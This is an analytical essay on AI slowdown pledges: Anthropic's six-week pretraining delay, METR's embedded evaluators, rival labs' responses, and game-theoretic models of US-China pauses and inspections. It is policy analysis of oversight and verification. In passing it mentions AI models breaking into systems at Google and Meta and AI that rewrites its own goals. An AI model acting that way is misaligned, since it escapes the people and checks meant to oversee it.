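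Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the new one. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining several models and be moving on to the later stages of their training, in which case the delay would be a normal part of its schedule.

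Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October is the best evidence against the idea that the company invented the delay for publicity. In it, the company wrote that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". Anthropic therefore recorded the decision before the original start date. Because a false prospectus carries legal risk, even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic rescheduled something.

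The prospectus is weaker evidence of how long the delay lasted and why it happened. "More than a month" is consistent with "at least six weeks", but neither phrase gives a date. In October, the reported reason was to protect the model's weights and other intellectual property from theft, and in November Amodei added alignment. If security alone had required the delay, a company indifferent to public safety might also have delayed, to stop competitors from stealing its most valuable property.

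Other commenters on StanislavKrym's post thought deception was unlikely. One expected an employee to expose a fake delay, and another thought Anthropic would lose a lot of trust for a minor gain. Both points are reasonable, since many employees would know if Anthropic had started a large training run in November, and some of them joined Anthropic because of its reputation for caution. But an employee could expose a secret training run much more easily than a private calculation that the delay would do the company little harm.

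Embedded evaluators could provide better evidence. Amodei had called them the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. If they recorded when Anthropic planned to start pretraining and when it actually started, they could confirm the length of the delay without revealing how the model works. They could also ask whether the chips would have been ready in November. Anthropic has already published both months, which would weaken any objection that its training schedule is commercially sensitive.

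### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged Clark and Amodei to be sincere. Sacks renewed his criticism in August 2026, saying that Amodei wanted a DMV for AI, a reference to the offices that license American drivers.

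Sacks made both attacks before either of Amodei's essays, so they show his existing view of Anthropic rather than his judgment of the delay. Someone who holds that view can interpret each new sacrifice as a further effort to advance the strategy, much as Dulles explained away Soviet concessions.

According to Fortune (2026), Amodei answered in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the largest developers and favour smaller ones, and that many of the laws it has supported exempt companies with revenue below a certain level. This answers the charge for a small start-up, but not for a company that has almost caught up with the leaders. Tech Trenches notes that such a company would face the same tests, evaluators and waiting periods as Anthropic with a fraction of its money.

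Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported a related criticism that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made after the second essay. He argued that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out. He also complained that Amodei had explained how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could switch it off.

The proposed speed limit fits the capture theory poorly in one respect, because it would restrict work Anthropic says it needs. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days would slow that work. But it would also slow rivals, and a company that feared falling behind might accept that trade-off.

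Anthropic's lobbying gives the critics a stronger argument. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported on 16 October that the company had been promoting a draft bill in Congress. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state safety rules, though Anthropic soon said it would revise that provision. In his November essay, Amodei asked for much more and opposed broad limits on state laws. The company either changed its position within six weeks or wanted less from Congress than it told the public it did.

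Anthropic could have postponed a training run for safety while also hoping for a law that suits it, so the accusation of regulatory capture doesn't show that the delay was false. The accusation is relevant to whether Anthropic should be trusted to advise on regulation, not to whether it trained a model in November.

### Publicity and the share sale

Tech Trenches also argues that Anthropic's warnings tend to appear in the same weeks as its product launches and financing. The first essay came ten days before the company released Claude Opus 5.5, and the second came eleven days after it listed its shares. The author admits he can't prove anyone planned this. Anthropic released products and raised money so frequently in 2026 that its essays would often appear near one or the other, whatever its motives.

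The order of events weakens the claim that the delay helped sell Anthropic's shares. The company first mentioned the delay in the section of its prospectus that warns investors about risks, and Amodei presented it as a safety measure only after the company had raised its $81 billion. The essay could still have benefited existing shareholders and employees, and improved the company's standing in Washington. One forum commenter noted that the six weeks would end around the start of a new Congress.

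### Too short, too partial

Amodei had said in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is between 6 and 12 per cent of that time. The limits also left Anthropic's business mostly intact. The company had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* contrasted the September release with Amodei's recent call for a slower pace. Many safety campaigners objected to Anthropic building such models at all. The Center for AI Safety organised a coalition that declared Anthropic was not a safe developer, and more than a hundred people protested outside the company in San Francisco.

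Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On that estimate, six weeks of progress in late 2026 equalled about twelve weeks in 2025.

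Anthropic's six-week delay can be expensive for the company and still too short to make the world much safer. A rival should judge Anthropic's sincerity by what the company gives up, but a government deciding whether the danger has fallen should look at what Anthropic learns or fixes in that time.

Another objection was that Chinese developers would not slow down. Freedom Bunker's report on the essay said sarcastically that China would surely adopt the speed limit too. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so six weeks would be between an eighth and a quarter of it. The lead may be smaller. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites the research institute Epoch AI's estimate that freely downloadable models, several of the best of which are Chinese, trail closed ones by about four months, and six weeks is about a third of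 that. The American lead would shrink by the full six weeks only if Anthropic were the American leader and no other American company overtook it, and the companies closest to overtaking it were American.

### What the slowdown cost Anthropic

Defenders point to sacrifices other than delay. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 other employees. If "dozens" means about 50, the total is around 150 people, or 3 per cent of the 5,300 it employed in September. They would make up a larger share of its researchers. Anthropic also said that it had fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its systems and was training sensitive models on isolated computers.

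A commenter on StanislavKrym's post counted the transfer of researchers among several sacrifices Anthropic was making besides the delay. The transfer may be a better sign of sincerity than the delay, because employees can see who has changed jobs and the company can't easily recover the capabilities research those people would have done. Anthropic would also lose less by extending the pause once they had moved. But nobody outside the company knows which engineers moved. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic said that safety work received 6 per cent of its research computing power in a sample week in July. A comparable figure for December would show whether computing power had shifted to safety work along with the researchers.

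Anthropic earned more than 80 per cent of its revenue in the quarter before the listing from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reported, and the company told investors that it needed a steady succession of releases to compete. Holding back a finished model therefore loses sales quickly, while a six-week delay to pretraining loses them later, when the delayed model would otherwise have been ready.

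Google was meanwhile gaining ground. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Some accounts treat these gains as a result of Anthropic's restraint. Anthropic's hold on releases may have contributed, but its delay in pretraining can't have, because a model that began pretraining in November would not have been on sale by 18 November anyway. Google's progress mainly shows that Anthropic chose to delay in a close race, in which a late model is more likely to lose customers.

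### The rise in Anthropic's share price

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day of the second essay. Tech Trenches inferred that the market "did not read six weeks as a cost", but acknowledged that the index compiler MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay. The shares were up about 7 per cent in the morning, so more than half of the day's rise came later.

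Investors had also known about the delay since the prospectus appeared on 26 October, so anyone who bought shares at the listing could already have taken it into account. The new information on 30 November was the delay's exact length, the 14-day wait, the proposed legislation and Amodei's assurance that there had been no incident. Investors may have welcomed some of this, thinking, for instance, that a law would slow Google or that better security reduced the danger of a ruinous theft.

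The rise in Anthropic's share price suggests that investors did not regard the whole package as a disaster for the company. It doesn't show how the six-week slowdown alone affected the price, because other events that day could also have moved it. The shares had also been trading for less than two weeks, too short a time to know how much they normally move. An analyst could compare the rise with those of other companies that MSCI added on the same day.

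What Anthropic expected when it decided to delay training, in October or earlier, is a better guide to its sincerity than its share price on 30 November. An insincere company would have made the same choice if its managers expected praise and a higher share price. At the time, Anthropic was about to ask investors for money and had to warn them that training delays could hold back revenue and leave it behind its competitors, which is moderately good evidence that its managers saw the delay as a commercial risk.

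### What the other developers did

In September, OpenAI's leaders adopted Anthropic's promise about evaluators. OpenAI also paused training that month, before Anthropic disclosed a delay. The pause followed an incident that might have led even a careless company to stop, so it is weaker evidence of general caution than a delay that no incident prompted. OpenAI said that it had a "real competitive cost", but gave no figure and did not say how long the pause lasted.

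A commenter on StanislavKrym's post estimated that OpenAI had slowed down by about as much as Anthropic during the autumn. If that is right, the two companies showed similar restraint, though neither had promised to follow the other. Anthropic may have found it easier to delay because OpenAI had just stopped, as it would in a model where one developer's restraint makes restraint more attractive to others. Amodei did not give this as a reason, and Anthropic's need for better security would be enough to explain the delay.

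OpenAI's November proposal did not match the delay. Altman and Brockman promised no new pause and complained that they were making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". The complaint supports the case for shared rules, but it also gives OpenAI a reason to wait for them. The company did decide on its own to publish its perplexity figures over time, despite their value to competitors. Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common standard.

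Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord, which commits them to evaluations but not to slower training. As far as is known, none of them had publicly matched Anthropic's delay by 3 December. Google and Meta knew of the danger, since they had disclosed break-ins by their own models. In September Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", the process that Amodei wanted to slow. Google released its four new models over the following two months.

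Those releases don't show that Google considered Anthropic's delay and rejected it. Google must have planned them well before the prospectus appeared, and the fourth came out before Amodei's essay. A decision to follow Anthropic would affect the next large training run, which outsiders can't see at Google any better than at Anthropic. It is also too early to judge, because all of this evidence comes from the first few days after the announcement.

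### How far the evaluators' access met the promise

Anthropic announced on 15 October, about five weeks after its pledge, that six METR employees had begun working inside the company. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in the previous year, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), so the pledge extended an existing relationship. The table compares what Amodei promised with what METR received.

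| Promise in September | Arrangement by November |
|---|---|
| Ongoing access like an employee's | Company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Evaluators report incidents | METR may publish on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance |
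| Evaluators examine training as well as finished models | Anthropic says they need access to how it trains its models and how its safeguards work |
| Evaluators verify safety commitments | METR has published a report on the speed of progress, with most of the evidence it found most informative redacted |

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify it. The METR team works separately from colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic. METR can publicly call a redaction unjustified, provided it doesn't reveal what was redacted. This gives Anthropic a reason not to redact too much, though readers then have to decide whom to believe without seeing the evidence.

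According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought a large say over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible during the negotiations. The day before the access arrangement was announced, METR publicly called for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. OpenAI had promised similar access, but thezvi judged in December that neither company had provided all that it had promised.

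METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Experts also worry about the companies choosing their own evaluators. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and noted that the large banks with which Anthropic compares itself have teams of resident examiners. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the announcement the best news he had seen all week.

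Such access allowed METR to report findings on 5 November that outsiders could not have learned from Anthropic's products. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3, with a central estimate of 2, and attributed about 80 per cent of the increase to the company's own use of AI. But the findings also supported Amodei's case for a speed limit, so their publication doesn't show what would happen if METR reached a conclusion that Anthropic disliked.

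Anthropic has therefore kept most of its promise to let evaluators in, but less of its promise about what they can tell the public. The 14-day wait is harder to assess. Amodei wrote that an evaluator could judge which research counts as safety work, but according to Tech Trenches, he did not say that anyone checks the wait or publishes a record of it. Checking matters because the exemption for safety work is broad, and a technique that makes a model easier to control can also make it more useful.

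### Why evaluators spread faster than the delay

Within hours, Altman adopted the pledge to give evaluators "employee-like access", because he could do so with a statement. The meaning of that phrase could then be negotiated for months. A promise to delay pretraining by six weeks is more specific, and a company that matched it would have to delay its own pretraining by six weeks.

The loss from keeping a promise alone also differs greatly between the promises. Suppose OpenAI would lose 0.1 by admitting a few evaluators if Anthropic did not, and gain 1 if both did. Its trust threshold would then be 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9 per cent, instead of the 2/3 in the original assurance game, so it would probably admit them even if it trusted Anthropic very little. OpenAI also had its own reasons to admit them, since it had just suffered the year's most notorious incident and would benefit from having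 outsiders confirm its improvements.

Amodei also presented the two steps differently. In September he announced the evaluators before they arrived and called on governments to require the same of other developers. The White House Accord soon added political pressure. He described the delay after the original start date had passed, and offered it as an example that others might find useful. Osgood would have advised him to announce the delay beforehand and invite each rival to respond in its own way.

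Google was also catching up, which gave it another reason not to follow. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that is behind races until it catches up, even if it intends to slow down. If Google does intend to slow down, its conduct in the first weeks of the delay will look the same as that of a company that never intends to.

Evaluators could help show which explanation for Google's refusal is right. If METR confirmed that Anthropic had planned to start in November and had waited until January, Google could no longer cite doubt about the dates. If Google then caught up and still refused to delay anything, neither disbelief nor the wish to catch up would explain its refusal well. More likely, Google would see less danger than Anthropic does or expect to gain too much by continuing.

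## Whether governments would believe each other's restraint on AI

METR's staff can check some of Anthropic's promises because the company gave them laptops and desks. The American and Chinese governments have given each other's inspectors no such access, and either could use military networks to continue work it had promised to stop. A government can also rewrite its own laws, so a rival can't count on a court to make it keep its word.

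### A promise about how to use AI

Patell and Guest examine a pledge about how the United States would use AI that outperforms people at most or all mental tasks, not about what it would build. Some analysts think such AI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning indefinite dominance in every field of power. Patell and Guest are unsure whether this is possible, because the owner would also need protection from nuclear retaliation. But a rival that feared for its survival might start a war to stop the United States from gaining that advantage. The United States could reduce that danger by showing that it would not threaten any state's survival, even if it could do so easily.

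A government's promise to restrain itself in a future situation is harder to believe than a pause. Rivals can at least look for signs that training has stopped, but they can't yet check a promise about a situation that hasn't arisen, and the government making it grows more powerful in the meantime.

The government would make the promise, but companies build the AI. Patell and Guest note that the government already buys AI from these companies, and that rivals may think the links are closer than they are. They cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. The Chinese government may therefore see an American company's pledge as American policy.

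### Why a sacrifice today may not reassure anyone

A penalty that would deter a state from breaking a pledge today may be trivial compared with what it could gain later with powerful AI. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. Suppose the United States agreed to forfeit $1.5 trillion, 5 per cent of an annual output of $30 trillion, if it ever used AI to threaten another state's survival. If AI made the economy ten times as large, the penalty would be only 0.5 per cent of output. Other countries might also be too weak by then to punish the United States, and American voters might not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

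In Patell and Guest's model, a penalty works only if it is at least as large as an aggressive government's gain from using its advantage. Aggressive and peaceful governments would then both accept the penalty to avoid a war. The rival would learn nothing about American intentions, but it wouldn't need to, because either kind of government would keep its word.

In this model, spending money in advance does not make a pledge more credible, because a bluffer has more to gain from being believed than a sincere government does. Burning money did not help Alder for the same reason.

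Patell and Guest's type-shift problem is that intentions change. An election may bring in new leaders, and existing leaders may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Suppose a rival would count American domination as a loss of 100 and a war to prevent it as a loss of 10. It prefers war if it thinks the chance of domination is above 10/100, or 10 per cent. Suppose also that the rival completely trusts the current president but thinks there is a 3 per cent chance each year that aggressive leaders will take over and stay in power. The chance that they are in power is 8.7 per cent after three years and 11.5 per cent after four. The president's pledge would therefore prevent a war if the decisive advantage were three years away, but not if it were four.

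### From declarations to escrow

Patell and Guest list measures that the United States could combine, since none is likely to be enough alone. In the table's third column, only the link between diplomacy and the type-shift problem is theirs. The other entries are inferences from how each measure would work.

| Measure | What the United States would do | Problem it mainly eases | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
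| Diplomacy | Repeat its assurances in regular talks | Type shift, because a change of tone gives some warning | Talk is cheap |
| Model specifications | Write respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI should behave | Type shift, because new leaders would have to remove the rule | Models don't reliably follow these documents |
| Hardware limits | Use chips that block certain dangerous capabilities | Power shift, because the advantage would be smaller | The technology may take years, and ordinary research could still lead to weapons |
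| Officials and oversight | Appoint leaders with a record of restraint, and give Congress more control over secret weapons and first strikes | Type shift, because one aggressive leader could do less alone | Congress might approve an attack |
| Escrow | Hand a third party assets that it would lose by breaking the promise | Power shift, because the deposit can be very large | A dominant state might take the assets back |
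| Active shields | Build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks | Both | It could deceive the sensors or keep other weapons |
| Automatic degradation | Install systems that disable its own key assets if it strikes first | Power shift | A false alarm could cripple an innocent state |

The last three are speculative, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today. One difficulty is that if the third party returned an escrow deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait for the money and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest depositing computing power instead. The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. To prevent this, the United States would have to attack the host and the rival at the same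 time.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent for automatic degradation. If a party reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

More modest measures also have gaps. A 2014 bill in Congress would have required the president to consult legislators about significant armed conflicts, which it defined as combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It would not have covered an attack by AI that involved no troops and was over in an hour, as such an attack might be. Stricter rules for secret AI weapons could also alarm a rival, who might infer that the United States expects to have such weapons soon.

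The most reassuring step would be to make domination impossible, for example by building only AI that refuses to help with it. For this to work, the rival would have to believe that every American system it knew about would refuse, that there were no secret ones, and that a system that respects sovereignty would not help build a successor that doesn't.

### Why an uncertain rival is easier to reassure

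These obstacles are greatest when the rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to use it. A real government would probably doubt both points, and Patell and Guest argue that the United States could then do much less and still prevent a war.

With the losses used above, a rival that is certain of American dominance prefers war unless it is at least 90 per cent sure of American restraint. A rival might instead see a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 40 per cent chance that the United States will get it first. The chance of American dominance is then 20 per cent (0.5 × 0.4). This rival will hold back as long as it thinks the United States is no more than 50 per cent likely to abuse that position, because the overall risk of abuse is then at most 10 per cent (0.2 × 0.5). A few credible measures might persuade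 it that the risk is this low. The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise needs to last only until then.

The rival's doubts may fade as AI improves, so a pledge that is enough now may not be enough when the United States is close to the advantage. The best time to build stronger guarantees is while the rival is still uncertain, but Washington has the least reason to accept them then.

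### What Washington and Beijing have promised

The United States and China have made only modest promises to each other about AI. In 2022 the United States said humans would remain in control of its decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made similar commitments. In February 2023 the State Department published a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. It asked states to test their systems and to be able to switch off any that behaved in unintended ways. More than fifty states endorsed the declaration, but China did not. The first version included the nuclear commitment, but the United States removed it from the text in November 2023.

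On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Peru that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China thereby matched, at least in words, a commitment the United States had made about two years earlier. Neither government can verify this by inspecting the other's command system, but neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles, so the statement required little trust. Rivals likewise matched the Cold War pledges most readily when they had little use for what they were giving up.

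In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They did not agree on what to call the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' texts. The White House wrote of "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government wrote of AI. China's foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

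The channel between Washington and Beijing is for warnings and doesn't limit what either country builds. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Washington has therefore not offered a slowdown whose credibility Beijing could assess.

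In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* cited a South China Morning Post report that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

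Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on which incidents to share. Such a channel could still be a step toward restraint. A country that reported an accident the other had already detected would show that it could be honest even when the truth was embarrassing.

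### How China has read the American companies' offers

American offers to slow down have come from companies, and Chinese officials have considered them alongside American efforts to hold China back. BNN Bloomberg's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that a September essay by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown and urged Washington to curb China's AI. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and wanted to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). China's foreign ministry called this fearmongering.

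The ministry had a reason to object even if it thought Amodei was sincere. A country without advanced chips slows down whether or not anyone else does, so Amodei was asking for a mutual slowdown and a second slowdown that would affect only China.

In *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), five researchers at Fudan University examine Anthropic's call in June for a joint pause. They point out that the company filed confidentially for its share sale three days before the call. They also argue that its limits on military use, which rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, mainly protect the American public. They cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help the agency use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. The researchers conclude that no state is inclined to restrict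 itself voluntarily and that corporate pledges may become tools of rivalry between states.

The report about the engineers matters to a Chinese reader, who has to ask whom Anthropic's restraint protects. But the researchers also treat the company's dispute with the Defense Department as part of a public narrative about its own responsibility. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits, the government had labelled it a security risk, and the company said this would reduce its revenue by billions of dollars. Dismissing a sacrifice of that size as branding resembles Dulles's habit of explaining away Soviet concessions. Distrust of the United States only partly explains the dismissal, because some of Anthropic's American critics say much the same.

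Chinese experts discussed the November essays by Amodei and Altman at a forum in Hong Kong in December. According to The Free Press Journal, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said "development is paramount". He wanted to restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said the pace should depend on evidence and market forces, not on powerful people with vested interests.

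Neither man is reported to have doubted that the American companies had slowed down. Both disagreed that China should slow down too, so better proof of the delay would probably not have changed their answer. Gong did want both countries to put the incident channel into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

### What monitoring adds

A joint halt would give inspectors something to check. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause involving a leading state and a follower six months behind. At first, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from the leader's discoveries. That help fades as the follower closes the gap, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

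In Gan's scenario, the leader could use those 12 months to pause alone. If it continued its safety research, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 80 to 29 per cent, compared with 27 per cent after a joint pause of the same length. But a joint pause could last longer, and after 24 months the probability would fall to 7 per cent. These estimates assume that the first state to finish developing advanced AI can end the danger from the other. If it cannot, the probability is 94 per cent after the leader's lone pause and 79 per cent after the 24-month joint pause.

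Each state in the model gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A state that secretly continues gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time, and leaves the other with 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both race. If inspectors expose the secret programme in time, the other state resumes work and the cheating state gets 1 instead of 3.2. The threat to resume is believable because racing brings the other state 1, while staying paused brings it only 0.6.

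If q is the probability of exposure in time, a cheat can expect

q + 3.2(1 − q) = 3.2 − 2.2q

The expected payoff from cheating is no better than the 2.5 from restraint if q, the chance of detection, is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they would miss most secret programmes, because a cheat gains only 0.7 if undetected but loses 1.5 if caught. The states have to trust the inspectors and the payoffs, but not each other's intentions.

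### Why the same monitoring becomes less effective

Both states keep installing chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. The later the follower starts to cheat, the more computing power it has and the faster it catches up, even though the leader's visible lead hasn't changed. Inspectors then have less time, so they must search harder to have the same 32 per cent chance of success. The table shows the burden this places on each state, in the same units as the payoffs.

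| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each state than a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. The cost of monitoring reaches that level after 18.9 months, when the follower needs only 6.9 months to catch up. From then on, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the states would rather race than pay for them. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China.

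The date depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause can't start |
| A state needs two months to resume work | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower also matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
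| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research | The pause can't start |
| A secret programme by the leader also speeds up as computing power grows | 12.4 |

Gan says the values the two states place on survival and control are not based on evidence, so 18.9 months should not be read as a forecast. The inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm, and the states risk nothing by showing them secret facilities. The model also counts being overtaken, even briefly, as a strategic defeat. Yet in the scenario, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still reach the most advanced level of AI first, so the follower would have little reason to cheat if only finishing first mattered.

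The example also uses milder risks than the scenario behind it. With the scenario's own risks, a race would at first be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than resume work. The leader's threat to resume would not be credible until safety research had made a race more survivable, so a pause could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Even when a pause can hold, both states may race because each expects the other to.

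The model leaves out the type-shift problem because it holds each government's goals fixed. In the example, survival is worth 1 to each state and sole control of the outcome is worth another 4. If new leaders in both countries valued control at 6, Gan's formulas would give a last date of about month 12. A treaty could therefore fail early because of an election or other change of leadership, even if inspections were perfect.

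The response time shrinks in this model because computing power grows, so a pause could hold for longer if the two states also agreed to install fewer chips. American export controls already limit China's supply. In Gan's scenario, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would lengthen its catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months. But the United States recently added controls that stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries, and on 4 December China's foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). Chinese companies are also turning to domestic chips, which American inspectors would find harder to count. A limit negotiated by both countries could give inspectors the same extra time without implying that the purpose was to keep China behind.
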